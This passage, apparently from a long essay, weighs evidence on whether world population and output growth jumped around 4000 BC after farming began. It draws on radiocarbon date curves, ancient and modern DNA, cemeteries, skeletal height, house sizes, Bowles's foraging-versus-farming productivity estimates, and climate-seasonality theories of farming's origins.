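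The central Mediterranean shows the same pattern earlier. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (Parkinson, Stoddart and colleagues, 2023) uses 5,263 radiocarbon dates from 1,330 sites. Its curve starts rising around 6,150 BC, when farming arrived, peaks around 5,550 BC, and then declines for a thousand years.

A simple model shows why farming might cause a burst of growth without permanently raising the growth rate. Freeman, Gil and colleagues (2024), in *A model of long-term population growth*, write the growth rate per person as

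f = r − S·p/K

Here r is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, p is its size, K measures how much the land can supply, and S measures the drawbacks of living together in larger groups. Growth stops when p reaches rK/S. A better way of producing food raises K, and the population then grows fast until it approaches its new limit.

Suppose r is 1% a year and farming makes K ten times as large. A forager population at its old limit would grow from 10% to 90% of the new limit in about 440 years, roughly as long as many European booms. Growth would then almost stop. Averaged over 7,000 years, this tenfold rise comes to only about 0.033% a year, slightly less than the rate Zahid and colleagues found for foragers. So farming could have a large effect on population even if foragers and farmers had the same long-term average growth rates.

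The European booms are therefore good evidence that farming caused growth where it arrived. They are weaker evidence for a jump in world population, because regional bursts centuries or millennia apart could add up to a gradual rise. The main boom across the 12 regions combined lasted from about 4,000 to 3,400 BC, and a crash followed. If world population doubled between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, western Europe probably contributed little to the increase in the later centuries.

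### Population waves on every continent

Forager populations boomed too. In *Positive feedbacks in deep-time transitions of human populations*, Lima, Gayo and colleagues (2024) started with 17 world regions and kept eight where they suspected the least bias in the dates. For each, they estimated when the curve began to rise and when it shifted most clearly to a new trend.

| Region | Start of the rise (approx. BC) | Main shift (approx. BC) |
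|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 10,000 | 8,500 |
| Europe | 6,250 | 4,450 |
| East Asia | 6,050 | 3,750 |
| South America | 5,250–4,850 | 2,550 |
| West Africa | 4,650 | 1,950 |
| North America | 3,150 | 750 |
| South Africa | 2,550 | 650 |
| Australia | 2,350 | 350 |

The shifts in Europe and East Asia both fall within about 500 years of 4,000 BC. This somewhat supports the date of the jump in the standard figures, especially if much of the world's population lived in East Asia. But the shift in the Middle East came about four thousand years earlier. Australia also had a shift, though its people foraged, so a large change in population growth did not require farming.

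Within these long rises, Lima and colleagues found shorter waves of growth that lasted 365 years on average. In nearly all of these waves, among both foragers and farmers, the growth rate first rose as the population grew and then fell. They attributed the rise to cooperation and invention, and the fall to competition for resources. They saw farming and the Industrial Revolution as examples of one general process.

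Growth speeds up in the first part of each wave, as it would under Kremer's theory that more people bring faster growth, but the method makes this pattern very likely whatever the cause. Lima and colleagues smoothed the curves and picked out periods of uninterrupted growth. On a smooth curve, growth is close to zero at the start and end of any such period, so it has to rise and then fall in between. The waves may be real, but their shape is poor evidence that population and invention reinforced each other.

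In *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* (2024), Wirtz, Antunes and colleagues used 178,833 radiocarbon dates to study the period from 7,000 to 1,000 BC. They found cycles of boom and bust on all six inhabited continents, typically lasting four to eight centuries. In Europe, growth and climate stability were both above or both below their normal levels 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Cycles in the sun's activity also matched the growth cycles on different continents.

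Shennan and colleagues had found almost no link between population and climate in Europe, while Wirtz and colleagues found a strong link, but only with how stable the climate was. The two results may be compatible, because Shennan's team used measures such as temperature. Wirtz and colleagues also checked their European curve against 20 reconstructions based mostly on settlements. The peaks differed by less than 75 years, which makes it harder to dismiss the cycles as a product of radiocarbon dating.

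Wirtz and colleagues removed the long-term trend before comparing the cycles, so their results can't show whether that trend became steeper after 4,000 BC. They do suggest that the smooth growth in world tables is misleading. Regional growth rates were mostly below 0.5% a year, but a population growing at 0.5% doubles in 140 years. Some regional populations, often recovering from a collapse, may have doubled many times faster than the world population did in any ancient doubling in Kremer's table. A world series with one estimate per millennium would miss most of these swings.

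### Genes: did growth start before farming?

Geneticists can estimate past population sizes from the DNA of people alive today. Any two people's maternal lines, traced back far enough, meet in one woman. The lines usually meet within fewer generations in a small population than in a large one. When a population has grown rapidly, few lines meet during the period when it was large, and many meet around the time growth began. The number of mutations that separate two people shows roughly how long ago their lines met.

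This method gives an effective population size, the number of breeding people in an idealised population with the same genetic diversity. It is usually far below the number of people alive.

In 2011, Christopher Gignoux, Brenna Henn and Joanna Mountain published the best-known genetic evidence that farming affected population growth. They used mitochondrial DNA, which children inherit from their mothers, and separated the lineages they associated with farmers from those they associated with foragers. They found that after farming began in Europe, southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, populations grew about five times as fast as in earlier expansions among foragers.

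A fivefold speed-up would pass the four-times test, but only narrowly. If the true ratio were 25% lower, it would fail.

In *Growing genetic data suggest a two-phase model for prehistoric population expansions* (2011), the anthropologist Hawks found the African result convincing. Rapid growth in West Africa began about 4,600 years ago, close to the archaeological date for farming there, although the margin of error runs from 3,000 to 10,000 years ago. Lineages from southern African foragers showed no growth in the last 20,000 years. The sample was small, at 425 people in total. Hawks doubted the European result because many ancestors of today's Europeans lived in western Asia when farming began, so the growth inferred from their DNA may have happened outside Europe.

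Choosing lineages by age can also exaggerate growth. A young lineage that many people carry today must have spread quickly, so a study that selects such lineages will tend to find rapid recent growth even if the population as a whole grew much more slowly. *Complete Mitochondrial Genomes Reveal Neolithic Expansion into Europe* (Fu, Rudan and colleagues, 2012) made the choice less arbitrary by using DNA from ancient skeletons to identify lineages typical of early farmers. Among 1,151 present-day Europeans, those lineages began to expand about 9,000 years ago, which supports Gignoux and his colleagues. But this result too measures only the spread of farmers' lineages, which could have partly replaced foragers' lineages.

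Studies that sampled whole populations mostly dated the growth earlier. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2011), in *Major Population Expansion of East Asians Began before Neolithic Time*, dated the start of the East Asian expansion to about 13,000 years ago. A later study of more than 900 people, which Asia Research News reported, found that populations began expanding 15,000 to 11,000 years ago in Africa, about 13,000 years ago in Europe and 12,000 to 8,000 years ago in the Americas. These dates fit the warming at the end of the ice age better than they fit farming.

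In *Human Genetic Data Reveal Contrasting Demographic Patterns between Sedentary and Nomadic Populations*, Aimé, Laval and colleagues (2013) found that African populations that farm today had expanded, while those that still forage had stayed the same size or shrunk. But most of the farmers' expansions began tens of thousands of years before farming. One explanation is that growing populations were more likely to take up farming later, which would reverse the usual view that farming caused population growth.

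Those dates depend heavily on the assumed mutation rate. For the Yoruba of Nigeria, the estimated start of the expansion is about 8,000 years ago with one rate and 16,000 with another.

The same research group then switched to microsatellites, short repeated stretches of DNA that mutate much faster. In *Microsatellite data show recent demographic expansions*, Aimé, Verdu and colleagues (2014) dated the African farmers' expansions to between about 3,000 and 6,900 years ago, and those in Eurasia to between about 2,900 and 5,100. Foragers again showed no growth. Both sets of dates could be right, because strong early growth can hide later growth in DNA that mutates slowly. Populations could have expanded once after the ice age or earlier, and again after farming began. But the margins of error for the recent expansions reach back as far as 30,000 years, so the evidence for a separate second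 expansion is weak.

Even the fast-changing markers are a poor measure of how much populations grew. In Eurasian farming populations, the average estimate of effective size rose only from about 16,000 to 26,000, while the number of people alive grew by a factor of hundreds or more.

Miller, Manica and Amos (2018) tried again in *Global demographic history of human populations inferred from whole mitochondrial genomes*, using 20 populations and mutation rates calibrated on ancient DNA. They found that every population had changed in size, but no change clearly matched the start of farming. They thought mitochondrial DNA might lack the resolution to detect such a recent change. They also warned that people carry "ghost signals" of events that happened far from where they now live.

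DNA from ancient skeletons avoids much of this problem because researchers know where and roughly when each person lived. Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021), in *Parental relatedness through time revealed by runs of homozygosity in ancient DNA*, examined DNA from 1,785 people who lived in the last 45,000 years. They looked for long stretches where a person had inherited identical copies from both parents, a sign that the parents shared recent ancestors. In a small community, even people who are not close cousins tend to share recent ancestors. This kind of relatedness fell sharply when farming arrived or soon after, which suggests that people were choosing partners from larger populations.

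The increase may not have lasted everywhere. *Admixture as a source for HLA variation in Neolithic European farming communities* gives an effective population size of about 7,600 for early European farmers and 3,400 for a later farming group. The smaller figure fits the pattern of boom and collapse, but the later group may just have been more isolated.

The genetic evidence makes it likely that farming populations grew more than foraging ones, but it doesn't show that farming started the growth. The expansions before farming count against a jump in the Neolithic specifically. If populations had already doubled fairly quickly after the ice age, the later growth would have had to be more than four times as fast to count as one.

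### Cemeteries, births and deaths

Skeletons provide the most direct evidence that farming changed how many children people had. When women have more children, each generation is larger than the last, and young people make up a larger share of both the living and the dead. A cemetery with many young skeletons therefore suggests high fertility, though the count can be misleading if a community buried children elsewhere.

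The demographer Jean-Pierre Bocquet-Appel compared 200 cemeteries and found that fertility rose fairly abruptly after farming began in the Northern Hemisphere. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites his estimate that fertility in the Levant, at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, rose from 4.5 to 10 births per woman. Zahid and colleagues cite a smaller general increase of about two births per woman. Researchers call this rise in fertility and the rise in mortality that followed the Neolithic demographic transition.

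Cemetery evidence of this kind can't measure mortality, so it does not give a growth rate. The approximate relationship is

growth rate = ln(n·s/2) / T

where n is the number of births per woman, s is the share of girls who survive to become mothers, and T is the length of a generation. The number of births is divided by two because about half of all children are girls. If each woman leaves exactly one daughter who becomes a mother, ns/2 equals 1 and the population stays the same size.

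Zahid and colleagues used a more exact version of this equation, with survival rates from modern foragers. They found that 4.11 births per woman would produce growth of 0.04% a year, and that 4.15 would double that rate. The table uses the approximate formula with a 25-year generation, and its survival figures are rounded.

| Births per woman | Girls who become mothers | Growth (% a year) | Doubling time (years) |
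|---|---|---|---|
| 4.11 | 49% | 0.04 | 1,700 |
| 4.15 | 49% | 0.08 | 880 |
| 6.11 | 49% | 1.6 | 43 |
| 6.11 | 33% | 0.04 | 1,700 |

If farmers had two more births per woman and nothing else changed, a village of 200 people would have nearly 700,000 descendants after 500 years. This can't have happened widely, so either mortality rose almost as much as fertility or fertility soon fell again. Infectious disease probably spread more in crowded villages and raised mortality. A delay of a few generations before deaths caught up with births would be enough to cause a large boom like the one in the European radiocarbon record.

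The cemeteries therefore support the claim that farming caused growth, at least for a time, but they are far too imprecise to test the jump in world population growth. In Kremer's table, annual growth rises from about 0.009% between 10,000 and 4,000 BC to 0.069% in the next millennium. With generations of 25 years, this increase requires women to leave, on average, only about 1.5% more surviving daughters than before.

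## Whether output per person rose or fell with farming

Even a perfect population record would not show how fast output grew, because output per person may also have changed. In DeLong's preferred figures, output per person rises by about a fifth between 10,000 and 3,000 BC, while his alternative figures hold it constant.

The table combines DeLong's population figures with two alternative assumptions, that output per person fell by 30% over those 7,000 years or that it rose by 50%, at a steady rate in each case.

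| Output per person, 10,000–3,000 BC | Growth in total output | Average doubling time (years) | Doubling that ended in 4,000 BC (years) | Doubling that began in 4,000 BC (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 30% | 2.5-fold | 5,400 | 80,000 | 1,080 |
| Unchanged | 3.5-fold | 3,900 | 17,000 | 1,000 |
| Rises 50% | 5.3-fold | 2,900 | 4,200 | 920 |

A slow drift in income hardly changes the doubling after 4,000 BC, because it makes little difference over a single millennium, but it changes the previous doubling much more. If income fell, the jump after 4,000 BC looks even sharper. If income rose by half, output had already doubled once since about 8,200 BC, and both doublings pass the four-times test, the later one only narrowly.

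A sudden change in income could also cause a jump in output that does not appear in the population figures. In HYDE's 2010 figures, population doubled about every 1,500 years both before and after 4000 BC. For the later doubling of output to pass the test, income per person would have had to rise by about two thirds in less than four centuries.

### Calories per hour of work

The economist Samuel Bowles (2011), in *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, estimated how much food people got for an hour of work. Nobody can time the work of early farmers, so he used records of recent foragers and of recent farmers who worked with hand tools, mostly where land was plentiful. For farmers, he calculated

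c* = K·f·c·μ / [H·(p + s·(1 + δd))]

The top line is the food produced, where K is the harvest in kilograms, f is the share people can eat, c is the calories per kilogram, and μ reduces the total to allow for risk. The bottom line is the work, where H is the hours spent growing the crop and p is the hours of processing per hour of growing. The factor s covers the extra growing needed to replace seed and storage losses, while δ and d allow for the wait between working and eating.

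Bowles assumed that farmers lost 10% of their grain in storage and kept 5% of the rest as seed. They therefore had to harvest about 1.17 kilograms for every kilogram they could process. Processing grain could take longer than growing it. In Mexico in 1944, the maize from one hour of cultivation would have taken 2.35 hours to grind with stone tools.

Before adjusting for risk or delay, cultivation yielded 1,041 kilocalories per hour and foraging 1,662, so farmers got 63% as much as foragers. After those adjustments, they got 58 or 59% as much. Farmers faced more risk because they relied on fewer species. Bowles assumed that farmers relied on two equally important crops and foragers on nine wild species, and estimated that bad years were equivalent to a loss of 8% of food for farmers and 2% for foragers.

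The comparison probably overstates how productive early farming was relative to foraging. Recent farmers had metal tools and much better crops than the first farmers, while recent foragers often live on poor land because farmers took the best of it. Only 46% of the harvest from one stand of wild einkorn wheat was edible, compared with 76% for modern einkorn. Land scarcity may bias the figures against farming, so Bowles raised all the farming yields by 7.9%, his estimate of the effect of doubling the land.

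The estimates for foragers were few, however, and varied widely. The probability of so large a gap arising by chance was below 0.5% in one statistical test but just under 8% in another. Bowles's results are good evidence that early farming did not make work much more productive, and weaker evidence that it cut productivity by more than a third.

Output per person also depends on how long people work. At Bowles's rates, farmers would have needed to work about 60% longer than foragers to get the same amount of food. But in his supplementary data, people who farmed without draft animals spent only 8% more energy a day on production than foragers. If both groups ate about equally well, farming would have been only about 7% less productive, though many of these farmers also hunted and gathered.

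*Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* likewise reports that traditional farmers use more energy per day than foragers, and infers that farming increased people's workload. Farmers could therefore have produced as much food per person as foragers by working more. Farming populations grew, which would have been difficult if farmers had regularly eaten a third less than foragers.

### Height and health

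Skeletons are more direct evidence of living conditions. Parkinson and colleagues estimated height from 361 skeletons and body mass from 334, covering 30,000 years in the central Mediterranean. Average height had been falling slowly since the ice age, and it fell faster from about 7,000 BC. Height and body mass both reached their lowest point around 4,500 BC, after which height gradually recovered.

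Farming seems to have worsened the decline in height, but it cannot explain the whole decline. The faster fall began almost a thousand years before farming reached the region, although that date is uncertain because there are so few skeletons. Studies elsewhere found that people became much smaller in some regions when they began to farm, but that their size changed little in others.

People could have become smaller without producing less food. Farmers lived close together and near animals, so infections spread more easily, and a child who is often ill may grow poorly even with enough to eat. Bowles made this point in New Scientist (2011), and it was one reason he measured work and food directly. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* reports that today's subsistence farmers have some of the highest rates of child malnutrition of any population, and attributes poor growth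 to both infection and food insecurity.

The timing also fits poorly with a simple Malthusian account, in which people should be worst off when the population is largest. In the central Mediterranean, height reached its lowest point near the end of the long population decline that followed the first farming boom, when there should have been more land per person. Disease or poor harvests could have reduced both height and population. So the skeletons are evidence that many early farmers lived worse than foragers, but we can't infer from them whether output per person fell by 5% or 30%.

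### Why take up work that paid no better?

If farming yielded no more food per hour than foraging, part of the reason people still took it up is that they could start small. Suppose a family gets 2,400 kilocalories from its best hour of foraging and only 900 from its worst. Farming, at 1,041 an hour, would be a poor replacement for all of the family's foraging, but it yields more than the worst hour. The family therefore gets more food for the same hours of work by planting a small plot and giving up its least productive foraging trips.

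Crowding strengthens this incentive. As more people forage in the same area, each extra hour brings in less food, whereas returns to farming stay roughly constant as long as land is plentiful. *Spread of the cycles* describes a critical population density above which some farming becomes worthwhile. The change is reversible, which fits the cases of farmers going back to foraging.

But Bowles pointed out that this reasoning does not explain full-time farming. A family that has already given up its worst foraging has only its most productive foraging left, so it should be reluctant to give up more. He suggested that a few groups went further because local conditions favoured farming, and that these groups then outgrew or displaced their neighbours.

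Farmers may have had an advantage in raising children. Unlike foragers who frequently move camp, settled farmers do not have to carry small children, so they could have more of them even if each adult worked harder and ate no better. This agrees with the cemetery evidence for higher fertility. Farmers may also have had an advantage in defence, because grain and livestock attract raiders and so gave them a reason to invest in weapons. Their greater numbers then helped them take land from foragers.

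Bowles later gave ownership a larger role, as WGBH's *Why humans took up farming* (2013) reported. A crop takes months of work before anyone can eat it, so people have little reason to sow if others can take the harvest. The Christian Science Monitor's *How did humans go from foraging to farming?* describes research that also pointed to property rights, along with small groups and conservatism.

People may also have wanted a more reliable food supply. They were building grain stores in what is now Jordan about 11,000 to 12,000 years ago, according to KUNC's *Why humans took up farming* (2013). Stored grain could feed a family through a bad season, but Bowles thought rot, pests and theft cancelled most of the benefit of keeping it for more than a year. Storage therefore explains settled life and ownership better than it explains a large gain in security.

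All these answers allow population and total output to grow without a rise in output per person. Farming clearly produced more food per hectare, so the same land could support more people even if each hour of work produced less food.

### Can house sizes measure income?

Archaeologists have recently tried to measure prehistoric income from the size of houses. The Global Dynamics of Inequality (GINI) Project has collected the floor areas of more than 50,000 homes from most parts of the world. Ortman, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) argue in *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* that floor area indicates household income in preindustrial societies, where most people worked in or near their homes.

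Their main evidence comes from comparing settlements of different sizes. In modern cities, total income grows faster than population, because people who live near many others have more chances to trade and cooperate. A theory of how people interact within settlements predicts

total income ∝ population^1.167

Ortman and colleagues counted each house as one unit of population and found that total floor area rose with the number of houses to the power of 1.156 ± 0.029. A settlement with twice as many houses had about 2.23 times the floor area, so its average house was 11% larger, compared with a predicted 12%.

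Two other patterns support the interpretation that house size reflects income more than accumulated wealth. Houses were slightly smaller further from the centre of a settlement, where households probably earned less. Larger houses also used a smaller share of their space for storage, which suggests that floor area depended more on the people and goods passing through a home each year than on the wealth stored there.

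The close match between the exponents is encouraging but indirect evidence that floor area tracks income. It shows that floor area varies between settlements much as income should, but a change in floor area over several thousand years may not measure a change in income. Ortman and colleagues also left mobile foragers out of this comparison, so it can't show whether people became richer or poorer when they settled to farm.

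They used changes in house size to study how growth relates to inequality, without giving a worldwide growth rate for productivity. A rough rate for one region follows from Chelazzi and Lawrence (2026), in *The emergence of urban scaling in Ancient Southwest Asia*, who studied 1,852 buildings from 80 sites. They estimated the typical house size in a settlement of one hectare, which removes the effect of settlements growing larger:

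| Period in southwest Asia | Typical house in a one-hectare settlement (m²) |
|---|---|
| Neolithic | 16.9 |
| Chalcolithic (Copper Age) | 23.0 |
| Bronze Age | 31.8 |
| Iron Age | 41.8 |

House size rose about 2.5-fold, or about 0.013% a year if some 7,000 years separate the typical Neolithic house from the typical Iron Age one. If income per person had grown at even this slow rate worldwide from 10,000 BC, the doubling of output that ended in 4,000 BC would have taken about 2,400 years and the next one about 840 years. The later doubling would then fail the four-times test, and the jump would come earlier, closer to the start of farming.

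The Neolithic figure is probably a poor measure of income, though, because house size may also reflect how people stored food. The typical house was 12 m² in Neolithic communities that stored food together and 30.8 m² in those that stored it inside their homes. A switch from shared to private storage could therefore more than double house size without anyone producing more. This difference is as large as the whole rise in house size from the Neolithic to the Iron Age.

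Ortman and colleagues trust the measure mainly because house size is related to settlement size, but that relationship is also missing in southwest Asia's Neolithic. Chelazzi and Lawrence found clear evidence of it only from the Bronze Age onwards. Unrecorded upper floors might partly explain why it is missing, but only at sites with private storage. No increase from one period to the next is statistically significant by itself, so the data support a long upward trend but don't show when any particular rise happened.

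### Growth without early inequality

Kohler, Green and Ortman (2026), in *Kuznets at -7000*, compared house sizes at sites around the world by time before or after the local start of farming. The average rose slowly over about nine millennia. They argue that this contradicts the Malthusian assumption of a roughly constant standard of living. Ortman and Lobo (2020), in *Smithian growth in a nonindustrial society*, also point to growing evidence that material conditions sometimes improved before industrialization.

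The conflict with Malthus may be smaller than it seems. Even if income stayed near subsistence, people could have learned to build larger houses with the same effort while eating no better. Kohler and colleagues smoothed their curves heavily and warn that some changes that look gradual may have been sudden. They also measured time from the start of farming in each region, so their curve can't show what happened worldwide between 4000 and 3000 BC.

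A rise in inequality might help date a rise in productivity, since a few households can grow rich only if there is a surplus to take. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) compared house sizes within settlements over the 2,000 years before and after farming became common. It used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all houses are the same size and approaches 1 when one house has nearly all the space. Regional medians were mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, with no robust change after crops, herding or animal traction became common.

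Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality's deep roots in human prehistory* (2025) reports that inequality began to rise roughly 1,500 years after farming began. We cannot use that delay to date a rise in productivity. Kerig and colleagues note that people who become more productive can share the surplus equally, or work less and produce the same amount. Competition for land and the growth of settlements could also have increased inequality long after output per person had changed.

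House sizes therefore give some reason to think that farming societies slowly became more productive over thousands of years. But they are not enough to date that rise to a particular millennium, or to tell whether output per person first fell when foragers became farmers.

### What counts as output?

Even with complete records, researchers would have to decide what to count. DeLong, in *Tuesday economic growth blogging*, distinguishes the power technology gives people over nature from the help it gives them in living "wisely and well". Farming could increase the first while reducing the second.

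Leisure is the clearest example. Suppose a household needs 10,000 kilocalories a day. At Bowles's average rates, foragers would need about 6 hours of work to get it and farmers about 9.6. Both would produce the same amount of food, but the farmers would have over three and a half hours less free time. With the 8% difference in Bowles's supplementary data, they would have only about half an hour less.

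By Bowles's figure, farmers had to harvest 17% more grain than they could process for food, because they saved some for seed and some spoiled in storage. Counting the whole harvest as output therefore makes farming look 17% more productive than counting only the grain left for food. That difference is nearly as large as the entire rise in income that DeLong assumed.

Output includes both the building of houses and the shelter they provide each year, which modern accounts value as rent. An estimate based only on food omits both, and it probably omits more output for farmers, who built more permanent homes than mobile foragers.

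Herds and cleared land are stocks of wealth, so only what they yield or gain in a year counts as output. If a family starts the year with 20 goats, eats five and ends with 22, it has produced seven goats' worth of output. Its milk and harvests also count.

These stocks could make farmers much wealthier with little effect on the growth of output. Suppose a community spent 2,000 years building up houses, herds, stores and fields worth three years of its output. Excluding repairs and replacements, it would add only about 0.15% of its annual output each year. Counting those additions would barely change any doubling time, but the community would end up with far more property than foragers who had to carry what they owned.

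## What drove the growth, and why it came so late

People in southwest Asia began to cultivate crops at least 5,000 years before 4000 BC, so the start of farming can't by itself explain a jump in world output after that date. Why people first farmed, how farming spread, and why world population took so long to respond are separate questions, and answering one may not help much with the others.

### A calmer climate

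Separate groups on several continents took up farming within a few thousand years of one another. A shared cause would explain this, and the obvious candidate is the end of the last ice age.

Peter Richerson, Robert Boyd and Robert Bettinger argued in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?* (2001) that farming was impossible in the ice age. The climate was dry and changed sharply from one decade or century to the next, and the air held little carbon dioxide, which plants need to grow. *The Origins of Agriculture as a Natural Experiment in Cultural Evolution*, a draft of the argument, puts carbon dioxide at about 190 parts per million, rising to about 250 as the ice age ended. At the lower level, plants may have produced about a third less seed. Floods and droughts that now come once a century might have come once a decade.

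A plant-based diet also takes a long time to develop, because people must learn to process the plants, remove toxins and make up for the lack of protein. In the Near East, people took about 4,000 years to go from first using plants heavily to relying almost entirely on domesticated species. During the ice age, the climate would have changed several times in that period. Greenland ice cores show that the climate became more stable about 11,600 years ago, shortly before farming began.

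The theory explains well why nobody farmed earlier, but not why some groups started thousands of years after others. Richerson and colleagues thought that farming, once possible, would prevail in the long run because people who get more food from a piece of land can outnumber and displace those who get less. Local conditions would determine how long this took. They suggested that nobody farmed during an earlier warm period, about 130,000 years ago, because people then lacked the necessary skills and culture, which is plausible but hard to check.

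### Harsher seasons and stored food

Some places near the equator were warm enough for crops throughout the ice age, yet nobody farmed there. Matranga (2024), in *The Ant and the Grasshopper*, therefore looked beyond average temperature to the difference between seasons. Slow changes in the Earth's orbit made summers hotter and winters colder in the Northern Hemisphere. By about 12,000 years ago, seasonal differences in sunlight there were larger than at any time in the previous 50,000 years.

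In his model, a band of foragers can use a hill and a valley. The hill yields 1 + σ units of food in July and 1 − σ in December, where σ measures how seasonal the climate is. The valley yields nothing in July but 1 − σ + γ in December, so γ is the extra winter food available to people who move. A mobile band spends the summer on the hill and the winter in the valley, but it can't carry stored food. A settled band stays on the hill, saves part of the summer's food, and eats 1 unit in each season.

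Matranga assumes that a hungry season does more harm than an equally large surplus does good. He represents this by adding the logarithms of the food eaten in the two seasons. Moving is then better whenever

(1 + σ)(1 − σ + γ) > 1

Suppose γ is 0.2. If σ is 0.5, a mobile band eats 1.5 units in summer and 0.7 in winter. The product is 1.05, which is more than the 1 it would get by settling, so the band keeps moving. If σ rises to 0.6, a mobile band eats 1.6 and 0.6, the product falls to 0.96, and the band does better to settle. Settling cuts its total food from 2.2 units to 2, but nobody goes hungry in winter. Once people live beside a store of wild grain, planting some of it is a small step.

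This would help explain why people accepted a life that left them shorter. It also avoids Bowles's objection to storage, which concerned keeping grain for more than a year, because here the food has to last only until the next summer. Some skeletal evidence supports this. When a child starves and then recovers, the bones can keep a trace called a Harris line. Foragers in the central Ohio Valley averaged 11 of these lines, while later farmers there averaged four, despite being about three centimetres shorter. The number of lines fell markedly in five of seven such comparisons between foragers and farmers.

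Matranga compared the dates when farming began with a simulation of past climate. Farming tended to start 1,000 to 1,500 years earlier where the gap between summer and winter temperatures was 8°C larger, with the estimate depending on which other factors he took into account. He also checked the archaeology of seven places where people invented farming independently. He predicted that in each place seasonality would rise, and that people would then settle and store food before they farmed. He confirmed 22 of his 28 predictions. The main exceptions were Mesoamerica, where some farming came before settled life, and eastern North America, where people settled only after they had begun to cultivate.

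### Did crowding force people to farm?

A third account reverses the usual order by putting population growth before farming. In 1977 the anthropologist Mark Cohen argued that forager populations grew slowly until wild food ran short, and that the shortage pushed people into farming.

Richerson and his colleagues replied that populations grow too fast for this. If a population starts at a share p₀ of what its land can support and can grow at a rate r when food is plentiful, a standard model of crowding gives the time to reach a share p as

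T = (1/r) · ln[ p(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p)) ]

At 1% growth a year, a population goes from 1% to 99% of its limit in about 920 years. Even 10,000 people would fill the whole Old World, at one person per square kilometre, in about 1,400 years. So if crowding were enough to cause farming, it should have done so tens of thousands of years earlier.

Crowding might still have mattered once the climate allowed farming, but environmental change seems to have caused little of it in early farming areas. Rising seas drowned about 8 million square kilometres of land between 10,000 and 5,000 BC, roughly the area of Australia, and could have pushed people together inland. But Mishra and Tol (2026), in *Climate change, sea level rise, and the agricultural revolution*, estimated that changes in sea level, climate and vegetation together altered population density by less than half a percent in the areas that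 farmed by 5,000 BC.

They did find that people were more likely to invent farming where the population was denser, but the result was only weakly significant. The result also depends on HYDE, whose maps of early population partly project recent settlement patterns into the past. If early farming made a region crowded, the maps could therefore wrongly show it as crowded before farming began.

High population density need not mean hunger, either. *Agriculture arose from surplus, not hunger*, an article in Cosmos, describes a modelling study of every known centre of domestication. The study found that in each centre, people domesticated plants when conditions were improving and local populations were relatively dense. If that is right, density may have helped by bringing more people and ideas together, rather than by causing a food crisis that forced the change.

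### How well the seasonality theory holds up

Mishra and Tol also repeated Matranga's analysis with a revised climate simulation and other statistical methods. Their estimates were close to his, but the evidence was much stronger for the adoption of farming than for its invention.

Each extra degree of temperature seasonality raised the odds of inventing farming by about 15%, compared with 19% in Matranga's estimate. But there were only seven inventions to study, or eight with New Guinea, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when Mishra and Tol used a method better suited to so few cases. They also studied 569 cases in which farming first appeared in an area, whether people invented it there or adopted it from elsewhere. The link with temperature seasonality held up in every version of that analysis, although the cases are not all independent because much of the data gives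 one date for a whole country.

Whether an area took up farming depended far more on its neighbours than on its seasons. In any 500-year period, the odds of adoption were about 21 times as high if people next to the area already farmed, or about 10 times as high when counting only periods after 10,000 BC. In those later periods, an extra 8°C of temperature difference between the seasons raised the odds by only about 23%. Population density made no clear difference.

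Climate probably explains why farming became possible and helps explain where it began. But in most of the world, the starting date depended mainly on when farming reached neighboring areas. Mishra and Tol could not tell whether farmers moved in or local people copied them.

### Migrants or converts

Farming spread from southwest Asia into Europe at about one kilometre a year, so it took some 3,000 years to cover the roughly 3,000 kilometres between northern Syria and Denmark. This slow spread alone accounts for a good part of the delay in world population growth.

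Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, modelled what happened once farmers reached a region. They adapted equations that ecologists use for competing species:

- dH/dt = γₕH(1 − H/Kₕ) − δₕHF
- dF/dt = γ_f F(1 − F/K_f) + ηδₕHF − δ_f HF

H is the number of foragers and F the number of farmers. Each group grows at its own rate γ until it nears its limit K. Each group loses people through contact with the other, whether by violence, disease, lost hunting land or departure, and δ measures how many. A share η of the foragers lost this way become farmers. The farmers' growth rate includes migrants from outside as well as births.

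Researchers ran many simulations and kept those that best matched radiocarbon dates from three regions of similar size. In each region, there were initially about 14% as many farmers as foragers.

| Region | Radiocarbon dates | Years until farmers outnumbered foragers | Years until foragers disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Iberia | 69 | 175 | 341 |
| Kyushu, Japan | 58 | 417 | 523 |
| Denmark | 102 | 458 | 735 |

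In more than half of the accepted simulations for Denmark, some foragers remained at the end. The fitted growth of farmers in Iberia and Denmark was too fast to come from births alone, so migrants probably kept arriving. In Kyushu the farmers grew more slowly, and the decline of the foragers contributed more to the shift to farming.

The model is a poor test of whether migration or conversion mattered more in general. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues chose regions where earlier evidence already pointed to incoming farmers, and they assumed that at most 30% of the foragers lost through contact took up farming. There are also so few radiocarbon dates that many combinations of growth, conflict and conversion fit them about equally well.

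Farmers took over each region within a few centuries, though farming took millennia to cross a continent. The advance also stopped for over a thousand years at the southern edge of Scandinavia, which farmers had reached by about 5,200 BC. After about 4,000 BC they moved quickly as far as central Sweden.

It made little direct difference to world population whether the new fields were worked by migrants or by local people who took up farming. A family that moved to Denmark added to world population only if it had more surviving children than it would have had at home. Migration and local adoption both raised the total by bringing more land under farming, which could feed more people.

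### Northern China, step by step

Slow spread can't be the whole explanation, because population also took thousands of years to respond in places where farming began, such as northern China. *Millets, dogs, pigs and permanent settlement* (Stevens, Zhuang and Fuller, 2024) combines evidence from seeds, bones and village sites there.

| Approximate date (BC) | Change in northern China |
|---|---|
| 8,300 | People are cultivating millet that is not yet domesticated |
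| 6,500–5,500 | Pigs become smaller, a sign of domestication, and more people live in settled villages |
| 4,600–4,300 | Harvesting knives appear, and most millet probably now keeps its seed until harvest |
| 4,500–3,500 | Pigs come to live mainly on millet |
| 4,300–3,700 | Foxtail millet replaces broomcorn millet as the main crop |
| 3,500–3,000 | Population grows rapidly in part of the central plains, and farmers spread to Korea and southern China |
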